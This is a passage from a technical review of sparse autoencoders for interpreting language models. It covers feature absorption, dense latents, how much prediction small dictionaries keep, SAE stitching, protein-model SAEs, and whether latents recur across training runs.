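A high penalty on active latents can merge a whole family of features. In the fruit example from Zhang and colleagues, where each child's direction is the parent's plus α times one of its own, a single parent latent is cheaper than k child latents when

λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

For k = 3 and α² = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.75. At that value, the three child latents give a loss of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The parent alone gives the same loss, 0.75 for one active latent plus an error of 1.5. At λ = 1, the loss is 2.5 with the parent and 3 with the three children, so the SAE does better by representing "fruit" and losing the separate features for apple, banana and pear.

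Under the formula, a parent latent can be better than child latents only when at least two children are present at once. With one child, a parent latent and a child latent incur the same penalty, but only the child latent reconstructs exactly. This limits how much the result can explain about language models, because a token such as "apple" usually names one fruit. The result applies better where an activation combines several related concepts, perhaps after a list.

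Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean this collapse, whereas the term usually refers to gaps in a parent latent. Their claim that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α² is therefore consistent with the finding that it reduces absorption in the usual sense.

That claim also depends on the smallest prefix having learned the parent's exact direction, which hedging makes unlikely. In a family of ten equally common children with α² = 0.5, the best single latent points about 13 degrees away from the parent, towards the average of the children's own parts. When three children are present, using that latent instead of a pure parent lowers the error from 1.5 to 1.05. This lowers the threshold for dropping the separate child latents from 0.75 to about 0.53, so a hedged parent makes collapse more likely.

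### Tests of the threshold

Zhang and colleagues first tested 30 combinations of family size and α² on artificial data. They calculated the loss of each option on every sample and found the penalty at which the parent began to give the lower loss on half of the samples with two or more children. This penalty was within 5.3% of the formula's value in all 30 combinations. Because the test compares the same two losses as the formula, it mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for a range of values.

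Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test of the formula, have no λ, so the researchers varied the number of active latents instead. In 12 of 16 combinations, the change from children to parent came within one step of the predicted number. All four misses involved families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent as well as latents for the children's own parts. The formula does not cover such dictionaries because it compares only a pure parent with pure children.

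To test this on a real language model, the researchers used public SAEs for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They fixed their first test and its pass mark in advance. For each family, they estimated the threshold and measured how often its words shared the same strongest latent. Families with higher thresholds should collapse less, so passing required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and a repeat on Pythia-410M also failed. They traced the positive correlation mostly to family size, because a small family is more likely to share one latent by chance.

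A new measure, developed on 50 families, compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent with how closely they match the children. Adjusted for family size, its correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The method was then fixed and applied to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Groups with randomly swapped children did not produce correlations this strong.

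The new families make chance an unlikely explanation, but the measure was chosen after an earlier test failed, and it defines the parent's direction differently at the two layers. The estimated threshold uses the size of the whole family rather than the number of children present at once. Because the penalty never varied, the test shows that families rank in the predicted order but not whether they collapse at the predicted penalty.

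Intervening on the model did not distinguish the parent feature from its children either. Adding either the parent's direction or a child's direction at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by 0.052, while random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore responds to something the parent and its children share, but the result does not show that the parent has a separate role.

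Hedging tilts a latent's encoder and decoder directions together, so the two should stay closely aligned. Zhang and colleagues argue that close alignment in the latents they checked, with a median cosine of 0.94, rules out hedging as an explanation for their results. But they describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, which is closer to ordinary absorption.

### Do very frequent latents carry meaning?

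Short prefixes contain many latents that fire often. Such a latent could represent a general feature, a mixture of specific ones or an artefact of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense latents, mostly in flat SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

They first tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of what the activations contain. They took the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25, removed their directions from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of latents that were active less often did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, though a direction can be active on most tokens without having a clear meaning.

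Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to their own. A latent can only add a positive amount of its direction, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting frequent latents may therefore overstate the number of separate features by up to a factor of two.

The researchers found six kinds of dense latent:

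| Kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | A main topic of the current text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

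Some of these latents have clear functions. At layer 25, removing the direction of one nullspace latent changed the spread of Gemma's predictions far more than removing random latents did. The change shrank when the researchers stopped the model from rescaling its activations in response, which suggests that Gemma uses this direction to control its confidence. The principal-component latents had no obvious interpretation.

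Context-binding latents track different topics in different texts, which complicates the idea of a general vocabulary. One pair tracked casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. For several such pairs, pushing Gemma's activations towards one latent moved Gemma's continuation of a text towards the topic that the latent had tracked there. A language model then judged which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the best pairs, it was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents seem useful in many contexts without representing any one concept that a person could name.

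Sun and colleagues argue against penalising latents just for firing often, as Gemma Scope 2's training does. Their results support this for the dense latents with known functions, but Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even meaningful dense latents may blend several signals because those signals often fire together. The hedging test, which adds latents to the dictionary, could help identify these mixtures. If a dense latent lost parts of its direction to the new latents, it was probably a mixture.

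## How much of a model's predictions does a small feature set keep?

A small set of general latents can replace a large dictionary only if the model still predicts well with those latents alone. Predictive coverage is the share of a model's predictive performance that remains when the model can use only a given set of features, and it is usually measured by loss recovered. On GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 768 latents has about 94% of the coverage of one with 49,152. But the smaller dictionary leaves nearly four times as much of the loss unrecovered, so the drop in performance is more serious than the 94% suggests.

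### Eight widths on GPT-2 Small

These figures come from eight flat SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They used the same sparsity penalty and 300 million training tokens for each SAE, and doubled the width from one to the next.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered (against zeros) | Loss recovered (against the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
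| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

With zeros as the baseline, the smallest dictionary recovers 0.915 and the 49,152-latent one recovers 0.978, so the smallest keeps 94% of what the larger one recovers. With the average activation as the baseline, it keeps only 91%.

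The ratio between the unrecovered shares is more consistent across baselines. The shares are 8.5% and 2.2% against zeros, a ratio of 3.9, and 12.4% and 3.3% against the average, a ratio of 3.8. Without rounding, the two ratios would be identical, because changing the baseline rescales both shares by the same factor. This makes unrecovered shares a better basis for comparing two dictionaries for the same model.

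The small dictionary was also at a slight disadvantage because the shared penalty left it with 35.2 active latents per token, compared with 42.4 for the large one. The dictionaries with 3,072 and 49,152 latents have the same L0, so comparing them is fairer. Between these two, a sixteenfold increase in latents roughly halves the unrecovered share, from 4.5% to 2.2%.

Each doubling of dictionary width helps less than the one before. The first cuts the unrecovered share by about a third and the last by about a tenth, although part of the first gain comes from the higher L0. Short training may explain some of the slowdown. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for an SAE to converge on GPT-2 Small grows roughly as the SAE's width to the power of 0.6. By that rule, the widest dictionary here would need about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest, but both were trained on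 300 million. If all eight had enough training, the small dictionaries might compare even less well with the large ones.

### The price of the last few per cent

Setting a layer's activations to zero severely damages the model's predictions, because every later layer then receives input unlike any it was trained on. Even a crude reconstruction looks good by comparison. The table allows a rough estimate of how much this inflates the scores. Replacing the activations with their average does about two-thirds as much damage as replacing them with zeros, although the average also contains no information about the current text. An SAE with no latents, only a constant vector b equal to the average activation, would therefore score about 0.32 against zeros.

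Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as a model with SAE reconstructions inserted. When they put reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% when the baseline was replacing the activations with zeros. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the 10% estimate as an example of how much inserting SAE reconstructions can raise a model's loss.

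The two figures are compatible. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with a layer set to zero and 2.2 with the layer replaced by its reconstruction. The score is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 0.98. Now suppose that halving the training compute for this kind of model raises its loss by 0.06. The extra 0.2 of loss then matches the effect of about 3.3 halvings, which would leave about 10% of the compute. The same reconstruction falls 2% short on the score and 90% short on compute because loss falls slowly as training compute grows.

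This also shows why a fourfold difference in the unrecovered share is large. If the 49,152-latent dictionary's gap on GPT-2 matched the effect of halving training compute once, the 768-latent dictionary's gap would match nearly four halvings, leaving about 7% of the compute instead of 50%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published the conversion for these dictionaries and each halving doesn't raise the loss by exactly the same amount.

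The compute measure is hard to use because it requires the losses of a family of smaller models trained in the same way, which few people outside the large laboratories have. Equal loss also doesn't mean equal abilities. A smaller model does badly on what is hard to learn, while a model working from SAE reconstructions does badly on whatever the SAE left out, and these may differ.

Loss recovered is even less useful for comparing SAEs on different models, because setting a layer to zero raises the loss by different amounts in different models, and the SAEs also differ in design and training. An SAE with 16 million latents scores 0.982 on GPT-4, one with 98,304 scores 0.980 on GPT-2 Small, and in the tests by Leask and colleagues, a Gemma Scope SAE with only 16,384 scores 0.983 on Gemma-2-2B. These scores don't show that Gemma is the easiest of the three to describe.

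There is some evidence that small dictionaries do worse on larger models. With the number of active latents held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same squared error, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards, so its 94% is probably too high for a large model.

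### Rare tokens and harmful errors

Loss recovered is an average over tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation. A small dictionary can reconstruct these well and still fail on the rest. Suppose 95% of tokens are common, and reconstructions raise the model's loss by 0.1 on those and by 2.0 on the other 5%. The average rise is about 0.2. If setting the layer to zero raises the loss by 10 on both kinds of token, the overall score is 0.98, but the score on rare tokens is 0.80. A researcher studying how a model handles chemistry or legal terms would care about the lower figure.

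The score also covers only one layer at a time. In the GPT-2 tests, the first eight or so layers run normally, and the reconstruction has to preserve their output. If reconstructions replaced the activations at every layer, later SAEs would receive inputs that already contained errors, and these could build up. So a score of 0.915 at layer 8 doesn't mean that 768 latents per layer would preserve 91.5% of the model.

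Squared error and variance explained are poor substitutes for the loss, because errors of the same size can affect a model's predictions very differently. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, an online post, compares an SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. One possible reason is that random errors are mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions, while SAE reconstructions tend to leave out information the model uses, such as an uncommon feature.

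When only the width of an SAE changes, its squared error and the rise in the model's loss move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two, and the GPT-2 series by Leask and colleagues looks similar. Between 768 and 24,576 latents, its squared error falls by half and its unrecovered loss by about 70%. The relationship doesn't hold across designs. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than the other designs Gao and colleagues tested. Variance explained can therefore rank two widths of the same SAE, but it is a bad guide to whether a nested dictionary predicts as well as a flat one.

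### Prefixes against small flat dictionaries

The smallest GPT-2 SAE learned its 768 latents separately from the largest one. A Matryoshka prefix is taken from the large dictionary itself, so it is a better test of whether that dictionary's general latents can replace the full set.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of a 36,864-latent Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B with five flat BatchTopK SAEs, the same dictionaries they compared using meta-SAEs. They matched each flat SAE to a prefix in both size and L0:

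| Latents | Share of the full dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 1/16 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 1/8 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 1/4 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 1/2 | 29 |
| 36,864 | All | 32 |

Cutting a Matryoshka SAE to its first 2,304 latents doesn't change how those latents activate, and no others replace the ones removed. A flat SAE of that size with an L0 of 32 would therefore have had ten more active latents than the shortened Matryoshka SAE, so it was important to match L0.

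The flat SAEs explained more variance than the prefixes. They also did less harm to Gemma's predictions at the smaller sizes, but this advantage shrank as the prefixes grew. Nested training is therefore at its greatest disadvantage in the short prefix, which holds the most general latents. For the best predictions from about 2,300 latents, a flat SAE of that size is the better choice.

A small flat dictionary may reconstruct better than a prefix of the same size partly because of hedging, where a latent mixes several features. The flat dictionary can mix features in whatever way improves its reconstruction, while the prefix must also work as part of the larger dictionaries that contain it. The prefix may therefore reconstruct less well partly because its latents are more meaningful. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure hedging in these dictionaries, so this is a guess.

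Together, the two sets of results give a rough estimate of how much loss goes unrecovered when only the shortest prefix is kept. On GPT-2, a flat dictionary one-sixteenth as wide, with equal L0, left about twice as much loss unrecovered. Gemma's shortest prefix is also one-sixteenth of its dictionary, but it has a lower L0 than the full dictionary. It also predicts less well than a flat dictionary of the same size as the prefix. If Gemma follows the GPT-2 pattern, the prefix would leave more than twice as much loss unrecovered as a flat dictionary of 36,864 latents. The two models and their SAEs differ in many ways, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

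### As many latents as dimensions

In both comparisons, the smallest dictionary (768 or 2,304 latents) has as many latents as the model's activations have dimensions, so it isn't small by that standard.

A set of 768 independent directions can reproduce any activation of GPT-2 Small exactly, if all of them can be active at once and take either sign. The 768-latent SAE falls short because it uses only about 35 of them on each token and can add them only in positive amounts. A wider dictionary does better because it has more directions to choose from, so the 40 or so it uses fit each activation more closely.

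A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has dimensions also can't capture variation in every direction. With 100 latents for GPT-2 Small, the reconstruction can vary along at most 100 directions, and anything outside them is lost, however many latents are active. Such a dictionary can't explain more variance than PCA with 100 components, because PCA finds the 100 directions that minimize squared error. It would be more useful than PCA only if it were easier to interpret or kept more of what matters for prediction at a given error.

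A list short enough for one person to check by hand would have a few dozen or a few hundred general latents. Neither the GPT-2 series nor the prefix comparison includes sets that small, so neither measures how much such a list would cover. Extrapolating from the GPT-2 curve would be risky because the unrecovered share already rises faster with each halving of the width, and below 768 latents the dictionary would be short of directions as well as active latents.

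### What the small dictionary lacks

Leask and colleagues used SAE stitching to find out what a smaller dictionary is missing. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, had introduced it in an earlier online post. The method moves latents from a large SAE into a small one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The combined reconstruction is

sum over latents from the small SAE + sum over latents from the large SAE + α b_small + (1 − α) b_large

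where α is the share of the latents that come from the small SAE. Adding a latent should lower the error if the small SAE had no way to represent its feature. If the small SAE already represents the feature, the reconstruction now contains it twice and the error should rise.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers compared decoder directions. For each latent in the large SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any latent in the small SAE. On GPT-2, adding a single latent with a similarity below 0.7 to the small SAE usually reduced the error, and adding one above 0.7 usually increased it. The researchers called the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents.

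Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) are novel compared with the dictionary of 768. Some of these would count as novel even without the extra width, since about 6% of latents had no close match between two SAEs of the same size. But 43% is far more than such chance differences would produce.

Adding the novel latents to the small SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the small one's (2.22 compared with 2.72). Features missing from the small SAE therefore account for roughly half of this difference, and the rest comes from features it represents less precisely.

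For the second half, the researchers swapped latents in groups. They linked a latent in the small SAE to one in the large SAE whenever their cosine similarity was above 0.7, then replaced all the small SAE's latents in each linked group with all the large SAE's latents in that group. For example, separate latents for commas and periods might replace a single "punctuation" latent. Adding the novel latents had raised L0, and the swaps lowered it. Once they had swapped every group, the small SAE had become the large one.

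Most swaps raised the error slightly, but on average they lowered it, so a minority of swaps must have brought most of the improvement. Splitting a general latent into specific ones often seems to reduce the number of active latents without adding much information, as the account of absorption and composition would predict.

An average over all text understates how much a small dictionary loses on some of it. One novel latent, "make sure", has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its closest matches in the small SAE. The two SAEs' squared errors differ by 0.48 on text where this latent is inactive and by 0.77 on text where it fires.

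*Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop paper, reports both kinds of latent in SAEs for Pythia-410M as well as GPT-2. Leask and colleagues also stitched two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and could again move smoothly from one to the other. They had to lower the cosine threshold to 0.4 for this pair, so the share of novel latents depends on a cut-off that researchers must set for each model.

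All of these stitching results are for squared error. They don't show how many of GPT-2's lost predictions the 657 latents would restore, and we can't infer this from squared error because errors of the same size differ too much in how they harm predictions. Measuring the next-token loss on text where each novel latent fires would show this directly.

### Small sets for particular tasks

Someone may need a dictionary only to detect a few concepts, rather than to preserve general text prediction. Leask and colleagues tested how well the single best latent in each of their GPT-2 dictionaries could classify text in eight datasets, with tasks such as judging review sentiment and recognising languages. Wider dictionaries were not consistently better, and the best width depended on the dataset.

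Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with 61 yes-or-no tasks, also on GPT-2 Small, and found that wider dictionaries generally did better. The larger number of tasks makes their average more reliable, but an average can hide exceptions like those Leask and colleagues found. For example, a small dictionary may have the ideal latent for French but nothing useful for a particular programming language.

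These tests also let the researcher choose the best latent for each task from the whole dictionary, which makes it easier to score well than with a fixed list of general latents. Even if one latent is enough for each of 61 tasks, covering them all could take 61 latents, and the researcher would have to know every task in advance.

### Coverage by explained latents

A model can predict well from latents that nobody understands, so coverage alone doesn't show how much of its behaviour people can explain. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how well GPT-2 Small predicts text when simple explanations of the latents replace the latents.

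Neuron to Graph describes a latent by short sequences of tokens that make it fire. Given text that activates the latent, it looks for the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced by any other token. For a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", a good explanation would include both phrases. An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" would catch every case where the latent fires but also give many false alarms.

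The researchers used these patterns to predict when and how strongly each latent would fire, passed the predictions through the SAE's decoder, and put the result into GPT-2. The explanations captured more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could. Dictionaries with more latents and fewer active ones did best.

Fewer active latents work better here, whereas in ordinary reconstruction allowing more of them lowers the error. Latents in sparser dictionaries are apparently simpler to describe, and here that outweighs the loss of detail. The result looks unfavourable for a small set of general features, since wide dictionaries kept more of the model's predictions even when only the explained part counted.

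But the method is biased against general latents. A latent for one phrase is easy to describe as a sequence of tokens, but a latent for female words would need a long list, and one for sarcasm or the topic of a text might have no such description. A person could explain some of these latents in a few words, so small dictionaries might do better with another kind of explanation.

### Protein structures

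Predicting the next token requires a lot of detail, but work on protein models suggests that other predictions may need less. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on ESM2-3B, a language model that processes proteins as sequences of amino acids. Another model, ESMFold, uses ESM2-3B's activations to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape.

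ESMFold normally draws on every layer of ESM2-3B, while an SAE reconstructs only one. The researchers therefore removed all the layers except layer 36, checked that ESMFold still worked, then replaced layer 36 with its reconstruction. They tested 17 proteins whose structures are known from experiments. The error is the typical distance between matching atoms in the predicted and experimental structures, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

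| Input to ESMFold | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| SAE reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| No ESM2 activations | 15.1 | 5.9 |

On a scale like loss recovered, the reconstruction keeps about 98% of the accuracy that layer 36 provides, calculated as (15.1 − 3.2) ÷ (15.1 − 2.9). The remaining 2% could be noise, since there are only 17 proteins and the differences between them are so large.

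However, the structures ESMFold predicted from layer 36 and from its SAE reconstruction differed from each other by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. This average difference is about as large as the predictions' distance from the experimental structures, though Parsan and colleagues take it as confirmation that the SAE preserves structural information. The high standard deviation suggests that most pairs were close and a few were far apart. The reconstruction preserved average accuracy, but it probably led ESMFold to predict a noticeably different shape for some proteins.

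Structure prediction also stayed reasonably accurate with only 8 to 32 active latents per amino acid. ESM2-3B's own task, predicting amino acids, needed more. With fewer than 10 active latents at layer 18, the model's loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0, while guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0. The rise approached zero only above 100 active latents. The tests used different layers, so they can't be compared exactly, but a protein's overall shape plausibly depends on less detail than the identity of each amino acid.

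Both tests limited the number of active latents but not the size of the dictionary, so neither result shows what a small dictionary can do. Parsan and colleagues did not report how well ESMFold works from a prefix of the dictionary alone. That test would be informative on one of their SAEs because its first group has only about 20 of its 10,240 latents, far fewer than the 2,560 dimensions of the activations.

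That first group contains at least one latent with a broad effect, which tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. The researchers pushed ESM2-3B's activations away from this latent's direction and tested the effect on myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Its predicted surface became 31.5% more exposed to water, even though ESMFold still received the correct amino acid sequence. Four latents picked at random, one from each group, had little or no effect. The test covers one protein, and four latents are a weak control, but the result fits the idea that short prefixes hold features that matter in many places.

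Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, used a Matryoshka SAE to look for hazardous proteins. They trained it on RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins, and it explained 96.9% of the variance with about 80 of its 12,288 latents active. They then trained classifiers to tell harmful proteins, such as toxins, from harmless ones, and tested them on proteins unrelated to those in the training data. In the best layer they tested, a classifier that used the SAE's latents scored 0.817, compared with 0.763 for one that used the original activations (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The scores varied by more than 0.1 between different splits of the data, so the advantage may not be real.

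The best single latent scored 0.819, as high as the classifier with all 12,288 latents. But Yu and Olson chose it from the whole dictionary using the same proteins on which they scored it, which inflates its score. They also didn't choose it for being general. Their classifiers used the full dictionary, and even its shortest prefix has 768 latents, again as many as the activations have dimensions.

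## Does the same small core of features return when training is repeated?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a small set of latents changes with the seed, it may still be a convenient summary of a model's activity, but it isn't a fixed inventory of the model's concepts. The same is true of a set that changes with the number of active latents, because researchers choose that number. A stable set would also save work, because working out what latents mean takes a lot of effort and the results apply to a new SAE only if its latents match the old ones.

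Whole dictionaries do not repeat well across training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order but different seeds. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run probably misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activations in a useful way rather than providing a universal list of features, which fits the claim by Leask and colleagues that SAEs find no canonical units.

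### Matching latents between runs

Latent 12 in one SAE has no connection to latent 12 in another, so any comparison has to pair them up first. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Their score pairs each latent with exactly one latent in the other dictionary, using the pairing that gives the highest average similarity:

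score = largest possible average of |cosine(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over all pairs (i, j)

Here d and d′ are decoder directions from the two runs. Suppose latent A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing the closest two first, A1 and B1, leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives 0.8 twice, and the score is this higher average, 0.8. Identical dictionaries score 1, and random directions would score no more than about 0.15 at the sizes tested here.

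Song and colleagues trained seven designs on Pythia-160M (16,384 latents, three seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (65,536 latents, two seeds). The table shows each design at its most consistent setting.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
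| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matryoshka SAEs were clearly less consistent than flat BatchTopK SAEs. Both designs did best with 20 active latents on Pythia and 80 on Gemma, so a difference in sparsity can't explain the gap. Nested training evidently doesn't make a dictionary as a whole more reproducible.

The score is weak evidence about a small core, however, because it counts every latent equally, and a first group of 2,048 latents would make up only 3% of the Gemma dictionary. Latents that rarely or never fire can also lower the score, since training hardly shapes their directions. Song and colleagues found many of these in ReLU SAEs. This may be why ReLU scored lowest here, although Paulo and Belrose had found it more consistent than TopK. Song and colleagues did not report how much such latents affected the Matryoshka score.

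A low score doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, either. On artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents gave each SAE several good ways to represent the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

### Agreement among the inner latents

Frequent latents repeat more reliably than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs for Pythia, latents that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 that fired on more than about 2.7% of tokens averaged 0.96. Frequent latents tend to fill the short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE, so its core may be more consistent than its overall score suggests.

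Wang and colleagues measured agreement between runs at different prefix lengths, using nine seeds and dictionaries of 4,096 latents for Gemma-2-2B. In Matryoshka SAEs with a first group of 128 latents, the order within that group had almost no correlation between runs, as expected if latents within a group are interchangeable. The correlation rose to about 0.5 over longer prefixes because latents tended to return to the same group.

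Making every latent its own group raised the correlation to almost 0.8. It also made the earliest latents more similar between runs but the later ones less similar, and the average over the whole dictionary fell below that of the Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-70M, however, Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes had more similar early latents than SAEs with one latent per group. When the two SAEs in a pair trained on different text collections, agreement fell by a further 0.1 to 0.2.

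### Latents that recur in 96 runs

Measuring how reliably a latent recurs takes more than two or three runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. For flat TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 48% were stable and 2% unstable.

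The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction and measured GPT-2's next-token loss. To make the comparison fairer, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because stable latents fire more often. Removing the stable latents still increased the loss much more. The reproducible part of the dictionary therefore matters much more for prediction, which is some evidence for a fixed core.

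The stable latents make up 52% of the dictionary, or about 8,500 latents, so they are not a small core. They are not always general either. One responds to reflexive pronouns, but another responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions. Unstable latents more often respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

The stable share also depends on sparsity, falling from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE for many sparsity levels, reached 72% at 64 active latents, compared with 52% for ordinary TopK, though it explained slightly less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test Matryoshka SAEs.

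Two runs can also learn the same space of features without sharing any single direction. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions. Another could cover the same space with the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, in coordinates set by the first SAE's directions. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in unstable latents, which lie mostly in a smaller space than stable latents do. That space is similar from run to run. Comparing individual latents can therefore understate how much two runs have in common, although the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

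They also built a new SAE by pooling the decoder directions from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often and training the result briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This selection method is a good way to find reproducible latents, because each source SAE started from its own random weights. But the new dictionary was as large as the originals, so the test doesn't show how much variance a few hundred of these latents would explain.

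### Distilling a core of 197 latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a much smaller set. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. They chose a first core from the shortest prefix of the public Matryoshka SAE in SAEBench, then repeated the following cycle seven times:

1. Train a new Matryoshka SAE with the core at the front, so that core latents contribute to every prefix's reconstruction. The BatchTopK limit, an average of 320 active latents, applies only to latents outside the core.
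2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction, which uses the core and the first group after it.
3. Rank the latents and keep the smallest set whose scores add up to at least 90% of the total.
4. Copy the encoder rows of these latents into the next SAE as its core, and freeze them.

The score estimates how much a latent affects Gemma's next-token loss. On one token, it is

|f × (g · d)|

where f is the latent's activation, d is its decoder direction scaled to length one, and g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. If a latent fires at 5 and the loss changes by 0.02 per unit along its direction, the score is 0.1. This roughly predicts how much the loss would change without the latent, ignoring whether it would rise or fall. It is much quicker than switching off each latent in turn, but less accurate.

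A latent's overall score is the 99th percentile of its scores across the sampled tokens. This gives weight to latents that repeatedly have a large effect and limits the influence of single outliers. But a latent scores zero wherever it is inactive, so the published formula favours latents that fire often. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens gets an overall score of zero, however much it matters on those tokens.

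If five latents have overall scores of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3, the first three reach 90% of the total and form the next core. After the seventh cycle, Martin-Linares and Ling kept only the latents in both of the last two selections. This left 197, or 0.3% of the dictionary.

### What the copied weights imply

Only the core latents' encoder rows carry over from one cycle to the next. Their decoder directions and encoder offsets start again from random values, as do all the weights of latents outside the core. So a core latent still responds to the same pattern, but training has to determine again how strong the pattern must be before the latent fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

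Agreement between cycles is therefore weak evidence that training recovers the same features independently. A latent could be in both of the last two selections only if the researchers had copied its encoder row from cycle 6 into cycle 7. If training had rediscovered the same feature outside the core, the method would have counted it as new. So the 197 latents are features that stayed useful after retraining, rather than features that separate runs found independently. Some may have entered the core only at the end of cycle 6.

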